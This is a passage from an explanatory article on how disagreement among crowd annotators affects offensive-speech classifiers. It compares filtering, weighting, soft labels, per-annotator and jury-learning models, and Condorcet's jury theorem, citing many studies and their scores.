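The table shows how much the share of tweets counted as offensive changes with the cut-off in the five-vote data of Leonardelli and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the researchers' estimate for all 400,000 tweets. For that estimate, they ran the five classifiers on the whole collection and assumed that people would vote on each group of tweets as they had in the sample.

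| Votes needed out of five | Tweets in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated share of all 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,084 | 65.9% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 5,041 | 46.9% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 3,368 | 31.3% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 1,979 | 18.4% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 866 | 8.1% | 3.4% |

The researchers used classifiers to select the tweets, so the sample percentages don't reflect how common offensive tweets are in ordinary traffic. The estimates in the last column are closer to ordinary traffic, but only for tweets with hashtags and keywords on these three topics. Going from one vote to five reduces the offensive share by a factor of about eight in the sample and ten in the estimate.

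A builder who leaves out disputed posts uses two cut-offs, one for each class. Requiring at least four matching votes keeps 72% of the sample, and requiring five keeps 42%. Filtering also lowers the share of offensive tweets, from 31.3% under a majority rule to 25.7% among tweets with at least four matching votes and 19.1% among unanimous ones. This happens because people agreed less often on offensive tweets than on harmless ones, so filtering removes a larger share of the offensive class. Unless the builder corrects for this, a classifier trained on the filtered data will learn that offensive tweets are rarer than they are in the full sample.

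### Training on clear and disputed tweets

Leonardelli and colleagues tested how agreement among workers affects training by fine-tuning BERT on sets of 900 tweets. Each set had 300 tweets from each of three topics, half of them labeled offensive by a majority of workers. They also ran a test in which they replaced the labels of the 3–2 tweets with random ones. The F1 scores below are averages over the three topics, and "5–0" includes tweets that all five workers found harmless.

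| Training tweets | Number | F1 | F1 with random labels on 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | – |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | – |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | – |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| All | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700. Tweets with one dissenter were nearly as good, so there is little reason to drop them. The 3–2 tweets were much less useful, and adding them to any other set lowered the score. Their labels still carried some information, since replacing them with random ones reduced F1 from 0.639 to 0.505, about what guessing would give on two equally large classes. Random labels also did worse than the real ones in every combination with the other sets.

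Leonardelli and colleagues argue from this that builders should neither settle close votes with a coin toss nor remove the tweets that received them. The experiment supports their advice against coin tosses, but their scores favor removing the tweets, at least for a classifier trained on hard labels, which treat a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one. Training on the vote shares themselves might make better use of close votes.

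The researchers also trained BERT on the full Founta data before using their own tweets. This narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.757 with unanimous tweets and 0.683 with 3–2 tweets. The large, general Founta dataset alone gave 0.667, so adding 900 disputed tweets on the right topics helped little.

Agreement among annotators mattered more when the classifier was tested on a new topic. When it was trained on 600 tweets from two topics and tested on the third, F1 was 0.719 with unanimous training tweets, 0.677 with 4–1 tweets and 0.567 with 3–2 tweets. Training on all 1,800 tweets gave 0.722.

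Filtering is more expensive than it looks from these results, because a builder has to pay for all the votes before finding out which tweets are unanimous. Only 8% of the sample was unanimously offensive, so finding the 450 offensive tweets for the unanimous training set would take about 5,600 labelled tweets, or 28,000 votes. The researchers also kept the classes equal in size, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when filtering makes offensive tweets rarer. Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. Training on unanimous tweets beat training on everything only for the Covid-19 tweets, by 0.752 to 0.736. Training on everything did better for the election tweets, by 0.742 to 0.730, and was barely ahead for Black Lives Matter, by 0.758 to 0.756.

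### Test scores at each level of agreement

The level of agreement made an even larger difference in the test data.

| Training tweets | 5–0 test tweets | 4–1 test tweets | 3–2 test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 and 4–1 (1,800) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 5–0 (900) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 (900) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that training on disputed tweets does not help with disputed tweets. But the best result, 0.574, came from training on twice as much data. When each training set had 900 tweets, training on the 3–2 set gave slightly better results on 3–2 test tweets than training on the unanimous set (0.567 compared with 0.552). That difference is too small to establish that training on disputed tweets helps, but it doesn't exclude the possibility.

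A low score on disputed tweets is also partly unavoidable. When workers split 3–2, a randomly chosen worker's vote matches the majority label only 60% of the time. F1 is a different measure from this percentage, but the comparison suggests that a score of 0.574 reflects close votes as well as a weak classifier. Classifiers have more room to improve on unanimous tweets, where every vote matches the label.

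The researchers then looked at OffensEval 2020, a competition that used SOLID as its official dataset. Most of the English entries had reached an F1 above 0.90. The researchers collected five new votes on each of 1,173 test tweets, about 30% of the total. They had first changed their instructions to count profanity as offensive, as the competition did. The new majority labels differed from the official ones for only 75 tweets, half of which had 3–2 votes.

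Workers were unanimous on 75.6% of these tweets and split 3–2 on only 9.6%. Leonardelli and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of 81 of the 85 competition entries, leaving out four weak ones. The average was 0.915 on the 887 unanimous tweets, 0.817 on the 173 tweets with 4–1 votes and 0.656 on the 113 with 3–2 votes. The entries' high overall scores therefore depended on the large number of unanimous tweets.

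That does not make the competition's test set unusually easy. The researchers estimate that workers would have been unanimous on 68.5% of the 400,000 tweets the researchers collected themselves and split 3–2 on 12.4%, a mix fairly similar to the test set's. A score above 0.90 may fairly summarize performance on everyday tweets, but it is little guide to performance on the tweets people disagree about.

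### Filtering and weighting in other experiments

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) groups filtering out disputed examples with majority voting and other ways of combining votes, because all of them treat disagreement as a problem to remove. Leonardelli and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jamison and Gurevych in which removing low-agreement examples improved classifiers on four of five language tasks. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag report that giving such examples less weight did not help in the same study.

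For hate speech, the effect of leaving out disputed posts depends on how strict the filter is. Dehghan and colleagues' F1 on their broader test set fell by ten points when they kept only training tweets for which all the annotators had chosen the same single category. In another experiment, they trained a model to predict the average strength rating and converted its predictions to hate speech or no hate speech. This time they kept tweets whose strength all the annotators had rated as 0 or all had rated above 0. On the full test set, the model scored 0.779 after training on these tweets and 0.784 after training on everything. The stricter filter may have lowered performance more because it removed every tweet with more than one category of hate speech and left a much larger share of tweets with none.

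Instead of dropping disputed posts, a builder can give them less weight in training. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, set the weight of each post to

|Δ| = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|.

With natural logarithms, a 5–0 vote gives a weight of log 6 = 1.79, a 4–1 vote gives log 2.5 = 0.92 and a 3–2 vote gives log(4/3) = 0.29. A post with a 5–0 vote counts about six times as much as one with a 3–2 vote. The weight of a unanimous vote also rises with the number of votes, from 1.39 for three to 2.40 for ten.

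Kang and Mussmann used these weights to train and test classifiers on 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers had judged for toxicity. They measured success by weighted error, the total weight of the misclassified comments divided by the total weight of all comments. A simple word-based classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong, but its weighted error was 1.8% because most of its mistakes were on disputed comments.

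Using the weights in training barely changed the weighted error, which was 1.76% with ordinary training and 1.79% with weighted training. The researchers also trained on only the 30%, 50% or 70% of examples with the clearest votes in each class, and found no consistent gain across the comments and three other datasets of images and health records. Like Leonardelli and colleagues, they kept the balance between the classes when filtering, which avoided the loss of offensive examples that a simple cut-off causes.

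The effect may be weak because a large neural network can eventually fit all its training examples, whatever their weights. Kang and Mussmann also suggest that weighting helps only when a classifier can predict from the text how clear the vote will be. In artificial data where this was easy to predict, weighting reduced the weighted error by 20%.

Other researchers put more weight on disputed examples. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) trains language models on the full spread of annotators' answers and gives priority to the most ambiguous examples. Its F1 was 32% lower on highly ambiguous examples than on clear ones, while the drop for another training method was 40%. Because the approach changes both the labels and the weights, this comparison does not show how much the weights contributed. Emphasising difficult examples can make a classifier worse. Kang and Mussmann tried focal loss, which reduces the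 influence of examples on which the classifier is already confident. At its stronger settings, the classifier put almost every comment in one class, and its weighted error rose to 97%.

### The posts that filtering removes

A training set without disputed posts suits a classifier that only has to catch obvious offence, but it is harder to defend when moderators want help with borderline posts. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, for example, studied "marginally abusive" tweets because Twitter wanted to avoid recommending them to people who did not follow their authors. Removing every post with a close vote would remove many of the posts that such a classifier is meant to find.

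Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets in their data that split annotators 3–2 and found few signs of careless annotation. Some contained a pronoun that made sense only with an earlier tweet, others expressed anger at nobody in particular, and many were rhetorical questions. A classifier that sees only the tweet's text does not have that earlier tweet, so more training examples may not help with the first group. They could help with the other two groups if people's reactions follow a pattern.

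Platforms could send disputed posts to human moderators and let the classifier handle the rest, but they would first have to identify the disputed posts. The researchers trained BERT to separate ambiguous tweets from clear ones, and it performed poorly. Disagreement among their five classifiers weakly predicted disagreement among the workers. Workers split 3–2 on 34% of the tweets where the classifiers had split 3–2, and on 21% of those where the classifiers had all agreed.

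Giving disputed posts a low weight in testing can hide failures on them. Suppose a classifier gets every 3–2 tweet wrong and every other tweet right. With the vote pattern Leonardelli and colleagues estimate for their 400,000 tweets, 12.4% of its labels would be wrong, but its weighted error would be only 2.5%. Kang and Mussmann warn that developers could use such a figure to excuse poor performance on posts that are disputed because they affect groups that few annotators belong to. They recommend reporting who the annotators were and checking whether agreement is lower for particular groups before using it as a weight.

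## Training on vote shares and on individual annotators

Builders who want to keep disputed posts can train a classifier on the votes instead of on hard labels. They can train it to predict either the share of annotators who found a post offensive or each annotator's individual vote.

### What a soft label pushes the score towards

The earlier post with seven offensive votes out of ten has the label y = 1 if labels are hard and y = 0.7 if they are soft. The table gives the cross-entropy loss for this post at several classifier scores s, using natural logarithms.

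| Score s | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Training moves the score in whichever direction lowers the loss. Most classifiers first compute a raw number z and turn it into a score with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the loss with respect to z is then s − y, where y is the label. At a score of 0.9, the slope is −0.1 with the hard label of 1, so training still raises the score. With the soft label of 0.7, the slope is +0.2, so training lowers the score. The slope reaches zero at a score of 0.7 with the soft label, but with the hard label it only shrinks as the score approaches 1 and never reaches zero.

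For a seven-to-three vote, the soft-label loss cannot fall below 0.61, the entropy of that vote. Some researchers subtract the entropy and minimise the remainder, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy depends only on the votes, so subtracting it does not change what the classifier learns.

Suppose a classifier is trained on a large group of posts that it cannot tell apart, and 70% of people would flag each of them. The soft labels differ from post to post but average 0.7, so the score settles near 0.7 however many people judged each post. The hard labels average the share of posts on which a majority of annotators objected, which is 78% with three annotators and 85% with ten, if a tie counts as not offensive. A score of 0.85 from a classifier trained on hard labels from ten annotators is therefore an estimate of the chance that most of ten annotators would object, not of the share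 of people who would. Both classifiers would flag these posts at a cut-off of 0.5, so the difference matters most to someone who reads the scores as measurements or uses another cut-off.

### Early gains on Wikipedia comments

Wulczyn and colleagues had ten votes per comment and compared both kinds of label for personal attacks. They trained two types of classifier, logistic regression and a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron, on short sequences of either words or characters.

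They used two measures, both multiplied by 100 here. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, where the annotators' majority vote determines which comments are attacks. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of comments by classifier score matches their ranking by vote share.

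| Classifier | AUC, hard labels | AUC, soft labels | Rank correlation, hard labels | Rank correlation, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

The higher rank correlations are unsurprising, since the classifiers trained on hard labels weren't trained on vote shares. The rise in AUC is more interesting because AUC measures only how well a classifier predicts the majority's decision. Vote shares apparently helped with that too, perhaps because a comment that six of ten annotators called an attack is weak evidence of what an attack looks like, but a hard label gives it full weight.

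The improvement in AUC was modest, though. For the neural network trained on characters, the best type overall, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 4.1% to 3.4%. Logistic regression on characters, the best classifier trained on hard labels, barely improved. The best soft-label classifier scored only 0.41 points higher than the best hard-label one.

### Later tests of soft labels

Experiments with larger language models have found smaller or less consistent benefits. In Shin and Schoenauer Sebag's Twitter experiments, with typically five votes per tweet, soft labels raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.6811 to 0.6832. The gain was larger (0.6491 to 0.6653) when the votes were combined using Snorkel, which weights annotators by estimated accuracy. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag recommend soft labels as a general rule, but in repeated training runs they found no significant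 difference between methods whose scores differed by almost 0.01, so the first gain, of about 0.002, could easily be chance.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on HateXplain, one on majority labels and the other on the shares of each post's three votes. Both got 69.1% of test posts right. On disputed posts, accuracy was 57.9% with majority labels and 57.7% with vote shares. Vote shares did one point better on posts split only between hateful and offensive, but that difference was not clear either.

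*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain on posts from the social network Gab that annotators had judged for hate speech. Replacing majority labels with soft labels raised the average F1 of the two classes from 47.8 to 71.0 for BERT and from 48.6 to 72.3 for RoBERTa. But about 91.5% of the test posts were not hateful, and a program that never flags anything would score 47.8 on them. BERT trained on majority labels had apparently learned to flag nothing. Its accuracy was 91.5%, and soft labels raised it only to 92.2%. The comparison therefore shows that soft labels fixed a failed classifier, which is different from improving a working one.

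The results on abusive messages to chatbots were less favourable. Soft labels raised BERT's average F1 from 45.1, again the score of a program that never flags anything, to 57.7, but lowered RoBERTa's from 61.2 to 49.0. Muscato and colleagues suggest that annotators agreed more often on these messages, leaving fewer differences of opinion to learn from. Soft labels still brought the classifiers' scores closer to the annotators' vote shares in every comparison, including those on irony and political stance.

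### Gains on disputed comments, losses on clear ones

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measured the effect on disputed and undisputed comments separately. Their dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them.

The researchers trained two Arabic versions of BERT on hard labels, on soft labels and with a separate output for each annotator. They tested each version on each of the three dialects and on all three together, which gives eight comparisons with hard labels for each of the other two methods. The training method hardly affected average F1, and the researchers could not rule out a difference of zero in any of the 16 comparisons.

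Soft labels did change the distance between the scores and the vote shares. The scores moved closer to the vote shares on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, and further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. Both effects could occur simply because soft labels teach the classifier to avoid extreme scores. For example, if two of three annotators call a comment sexist and soft labels lower its score from 0.95 to 0.80, the distance to the vote share of 0.67 shrinks from 0.28 to 0.13. If all three call it sexist, the same change in score increases the distance from 0.05 to 0.20.

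A classifier that had learned which comments divide people would give less extreme scores to those comments only. To test this, Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked comments by how close their scores were to 0.5 and calculated the probability that a disputed comment ranked above a unanimous one. The probability was 0.60 to 0.66 for classifiers trained on soft labels, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for a simple classifier based on word counts. Soft labels usually improved the ranking slightly over hard ones, but not enough to identify disputed comments reliably.

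The researchers also gave the task to language models that they had not trained on these comments. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment, and asked how many had called it sexist. Asking for a count brought the model's answers closer to the vote shares in all three dialects than asking a yes-or-no question did, and raised its average F1 on the combined test set from 0.799 to 0.809. Four smaller models built for Arabic usually became less accurate when asked for a count, and one of them mostly gave numbers above three.

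Language models can also learn to state how divided people would be. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained a model to give a label, an explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Their data included 9,649 of the tweets with five votes each that Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had collected. Part of the training reward is

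R = 1 − |p_model − p_human|,

where p_human is the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive, and p_model is the share implied by the model's answer. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, the answer "offensive" with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.7, and the same answer with a confidence of 0.6 earns 1. The answer "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 implies a share of 0.4 and earns 0.8. A hesitant answer on the minority's side therefore earns more than an overconfident one on the majority's side. Lu and colleagues report that their method as a whole, which also rewards good explanations, kept the model's accuracy and reduced its overconfidence on disputed texts.

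### A separate output for each annotator

A vote share does not record who cast the votes. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each judged for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people from outside that group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, all three immigrants had seen hate speech and the other three had not. The soft label of such a tweet is 0.5, the same as if the three-to-three split had nothing to do with group membership.

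Per-annotator models keep this information. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared three designs on the Gab Hate Corpus, the same 27,665 posts that Muscato, Passaro and colleagues later used. Eighteen annotators had labelled the corpus, with about three labelling each post.

The simplest design, an ensemble, trains a separate BERT classifier for each annotator. The other two designs each use one BERT model for all annotators. This model turns the post into a list of 768 numbers. In the multi-label design, a single layer turns these numbers into 18 predicted votes. The multi-task design has a separate output layer for each annotator. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 judged a post, the loss is the sum of the errors on those three outputs, and the other 15 are ignored. The shared BERT model learns from every post, while each output layer learns only from its own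 annotator's votes. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 votes and takes the majority.

| Training on Gab posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The multi-task model beat majority training by about two points and varied less between runs. It wrongly flagged fewer posts as hateful but missed more hateful ones. The ensemble did worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a classifier on their labels alone. BERT can learn to find hateful Gab posts from majority labels (first row), although the BERT baseline of Muscato and colleagues failed to do so.

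Davani and colleagues argue that majority labels can contradict each other. Three annotators may find a phrase hateful in one post, while three others accept the same phrase in another. A classifier is then trained on inconsistent examples, even if each annotator was consistent. A model with a separate output for each annotator can learn that some annotators object to the phrase and others don't.

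The multi-task model needs enough labels from each annotator. The researchers also tried it on Reddit posts labelled for emotions by 82 annotators, some of whom had contributed fewer than 100 labels. It did worse than majority training on four of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four of six, though the two methods' scores still overlapped.

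The spread of the predicted votes also showed where annotators were likely to disagree. On Gab, it correlated more strongly with actual disagreement than two standard estimates of a classifier's uncertainty did. Predicting disagreement may have been easier on Gab than in Arabic because over 90% of the Gab posts were not hateful, so the task was partly to find the few posts that anyone might call hateful.

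### Attempts to repeat the gain

On Twitter's tweets, the per-annotator designs did not help when Shin and Schoenauer Sebag searched for the best settings for each method separately. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.6854 for majority training, 0.6818 for the multi-label design and 0.6756 for the multi-task design, and the differences were not significant. In further experiments with fixed training settings, the multi-label and multi-task designs both beat majority training. Because this advantage appeared only without a search for good settings, it may be weak evidence about the labels.

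HateXplain is harder for these models because many annotators labelled few posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a third classifier with 106 outputs, one for each annotator who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged the outputs into one prediction.

| HateXplain test posts | Hard labels | Soft labels | 106 annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
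| Accuracy on disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an offensive majority | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Probability given to the wrong class in boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The last row covers only errors on posts whose annotators were split between hateful and offensive. The researchers read the lower probabilities as an improvement, because an error is more dangerous when the classifier assigns it a high probability. But averaging outputs that disagree makes any prediction less certain, including correct ones. The lower figure helps moderators only if the classifier still assigns higher probabilities to its correct predictions.

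The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the labels and that changes in training cannot fix it. Their figures support this only in part, because they scored all three classifiers against majority labels, which they consider unreliable on disputed posts. Under this test, a classifier that correctly predicts a 60–40 split in opinion scores no higher than one that is 99% sure of the majority label.

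### Grouping annotators who agree

One way to get more training examples per output is to treat similar annotators as one person. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 datasets in 18 languages, 13 of them for hate speech. They calculated agreement between every pair of annotators on the posts both judged, using Cohen's kappa for hate speech. They grouped annotators with high agreement, usually into three clusters, and took a majority vote within each cluster. The classifier predicts one vote per cluster, and the majority of these votes becomes the final label.

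On hate speech, the average F1 across languages was 61.2 for majority training, 69.0 for an ensemble, 73.6 for the multi-label design and 73.9 for the multi-task design. Majority training was not the best method in any of the 13 languages.

But some of the baselines were very weak. In isiZulu, majority training scored 21.0 and the multi-task design 89.7. In English, where the data was again the Gab corpus, the scores were 47.4 and 73.6. In both languages, majority training scored about as well as a program that gives every post the same label. Without these two languages, the multi-task advantage shrinks from 12.7 points to 6.3. The median gain over all 13 languages is 6.4 points, still larger than the gain Davani and colleagues found on Gab.

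Clustering explains only part of this. In seven of the 13 languages, the same three or four people judged every post, so Belay and colleagues treated each person as a separate cluster. Among the other six languages, clusters gave better results than individual annotators in five with the multi-label design, but in only three with the multi-task design. The study is therefore better evidence for predicting several votes at once than for any particular way of grouping the voters.

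### Letting the user choose a jury

The per-annotator models described so far count every predicted vote equally, whereas jury learning lets the user decide whose predicted votes count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Jury Learning* from 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators had also answered questions about their gender, race, politics and other characteristics.

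Separate output layers would not work with so many annotators, since most had rated only about 20 comments. The researchers instead borrowed a method from film recommendation systems. The model represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups as lists of numbers, and combines them to predict the annotator's rating of the comment. It can then use the ratings of similar people to make up for limited data on an individual.

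To get a decision, the user specifies the characteristics of each juror, typically for a jury of twelve. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this for many juries with the same specification and returns the median of their averages. An average above 1 counts as toxic.

For example, suppose the system predicts a rating of 0.6 for every juror from one group and 1.6 for every juror from another. A jury with six jurors from each group averages 1.1, so the comment is labeled toxic. With seven from the first group and five from the second, the average is 1.02 and the label stays the same. With eight and four, the average is 0.93 and the comment is no longer labeled toxic. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that reverses a decision, which shows the user how much the decision depends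 on the choice of jury.

On comments not used in training, the model's predictions differed from each annotator's rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. Part of that information may just be how strict each annotator is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each annotator made a toxicity model much more accurate.

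The standard classifier's error also varied more between groups, from 0.83 for Asian annotators to 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the jury model. The jury model even predicted the average rating of ten known annotators better, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41, because it took into account who those ten people were.

The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and could analyse 16 of their answers. The proportion of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. This is evidence that the choice of annotators affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors' votes are also statistical predictions of how people who never saw the comment would judge it, and a jury can only include groups that the dataset recorded.

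### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

These methods are hard to compare when each team uses its own data and baseline. The Learning With Disagreements competitions give all teams the same datasets, including individual votes. The first, in 2021, mixed text and image tasks and attracted few entries. The second, in 2023, focused on hateful, abusive and sexist language and attracted about 30 teams. The teams had to predict vote shares, and the organisers ranked them by cross-entropy, where lower is better.

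| 2023 dataset | Texts | Votes per text | Annotators | Unanimous | Best cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 1,120 | 6 | 6 | 69% | 0.235 |
| Arabic tweets, sexism | 943 | 3 | 3 | 65% | 0.469 |
| Messages to chatbots | 4,050 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 86% | 0.185 |
| Tweets on three US topics | 10,753 | 5 | over 800 | 42% | 0.472 |

The last dataset is the one Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues built around disputed US tweets. Its best score is almost the same as the best score for Arabic sexism, but people disagreed more about the US tweets, so even a perfect prediction of the vote shares would have a higher loss on them. If the test sets had the same mix of votes as the full collections, the lowest possible loss was about 0.34 for the US tweets and 0.22 for the Arabic ones. The best entry was therefore about 0.13 above the minimum for the US tweets and 0.25 above it for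 the Arabic ones. The Arabic dataset's small size may partly explain its larger gap.

For the US tweets, a program that predicted the average vote share of 0.34 for every tweet would score about 0.64. The best entry closed a little over half the gap between that score and the lowest possible score. So vote shares are partly predictable from the text, even in a collection with many disputed tweets.

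*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which had datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference but none on offensive speech. The competition replaced cross-entropy with simpler distances between predicted and actual vote shares, and added a second task of predicting how each annotator would vote. The three best teams predicted individual votes first and then combined them into soft labels.

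In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, one of these teams (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels, asked it to label a new text as that person would, and pooled the answers for all the annotators. The winning team used a similar method and added further training. It found that examples of an annotator's labels helped a great deal, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference.

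Individual votes remained hard to predict when there were many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, and only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, with an error rate of 28.9% compared with 31.6%. The gains were much larger on the two datasets where four people did all the labelling. Those annotators also wrote explanations of their choices, which the best systems used. All the annotators in the test sets also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well such models predict the votes of new annotators.

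### Why the results differ

The experiments with separate annotator outputs differed greatly in how much they had to learn from.

| Data | Votes per post | Annotator outputs | Labels per annotator | Effect compared with majority training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab (Davani and colleagues) | about 3 | 18 | about 4,800 | F1 rose from 57.3 to 59.5 |
| Twitter (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag) | about 5 | 200 | about 9,500 | No significant difference |
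| HateXplain (Muhumuza and colleagues) | 3 | 106 | 50 or more | Accuracy on disputed posts fell from 0.579 to 0.545 |
| Arabic comments (Bazaid and Zubiaga) | 3 | 3 per dialect | about 1,500 | No clear change in average F1 |

Too few labels per annotator could explain the poor result on HateXplain, but not the one on Twitter, where each annotator had supplied thousands. The per-annotator designs did better on Twitter only in the experiments with fixed settings. Weak baselines inflate some of the gains in the Gab and isiZulu studies.

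The datasets also differ in whether the same people judged every post. Suppose 6 of the 18 Gab annotators would call a post hateful. If three of the 18 are chosen at random to judge it, there is about a 25% chance that at least two come from those six, which makes the majority label the opposite of the whole pool's view. A model that predicts all 18 votes could correct this. In the Arabic data, the same three speakers judged all the comments in their dialect, so there were no missing votes to predict, and taking the majority of three predicted votes is an attempt to predict the same label as ordinary training. Even on Gab, the usual test misses part of the benefit, because a correct prediction of the 18 annotators' view counts as an error if two of the three actual voters disagreed with it.

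The number of votes per post matters most for soft labels. If 70% of people would flag a post, ten votes give a share between 0.5 and 0.9 about 92% of the time. With three votes, the share is 0.67 in 44% of cases and is off by at least 0.3 in the rest. These errors average out over many similar posts, but a classifier needs more posts to learn the same thing when each has fewer votes. This may be one reason soft labels helped more on Wikipedia comments than on HateXplain. The two experiments also used different classifiers and different classes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of votes. Training one classifier on three, five and ten votes for the same posts would test this better.

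The measured benefit of soft labels also depends on the metric. On Wikipedia comments, soft labels raised the rank correlation with the vote share by nine points but raised AUC by less than one.

Finally, most per-annotator models combine their outputs into a single label. In the earlier example, only Carla flagged the posts that mock a regional accent. A model with three outputs might learn this perfectly and predict 0.05 for Ana, 0.05 for Ben and 0.95 for Carla on a new post of this kind. The majority label would still be "not offensive", and the average of 0.35 is almost what a classifier trained on soft labels would give. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can erase minority views that individual outputs have learned. They suggest testing jury learning next, but HateXplain lacks the information about annotators' backgrounds needed to choose a jury by group.

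## Whether the majority should decide

Most dataset builders label disputed posts by majority vote, and many models that predict individual votes then combine their predictions the same way. The best-known argument for trusting the majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version of the theorem. Applied to offensive posts, it has these premises:

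1. Each post has a right label, which does not depend on how people vote.
2. Every annotator has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.
3. Annotators' mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If all of this holds, the majority of an odd number of annotators is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches 100% as more people vote.

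Suppose three annotators are each independently right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five annotators and 90.1% with nine. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three votes and 26.7% with nine, so extra votes make the labels worse.

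Even when the premises hold, the labels can be poor if offensive posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are offensive, and three annotators are each right 70% of the time on both offensive and harmless posts. The majority correctly labels about 78 of the offensive posts, but it also labels 194 of the 900 harmless ones offensive, so only 29% of the posts labeled offensive actually are. Real annotators probably do much better on harmless posts, since many contain nothing that anyone would flag.

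### A right answer for each post

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct answer the "main metaphysical assumption" behind such theorems. A criminal trial has such an answer, since the defendant either committed the crime or did not. But offence is partly a reaction, and two people can react differently to the same post without either being mistaken.

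A defender of majority voting can reply that what most people think is still a matter of fact. If the right label is the one most of the population would choose, a randomly drawn person is right more than half the time by definition. Random draws also make the votes independent. The theorem then describes how well a sample reflects the population, though a few votes are a poor guide when opinion is nearly even. This reply assumes that the population's view should decide the label.

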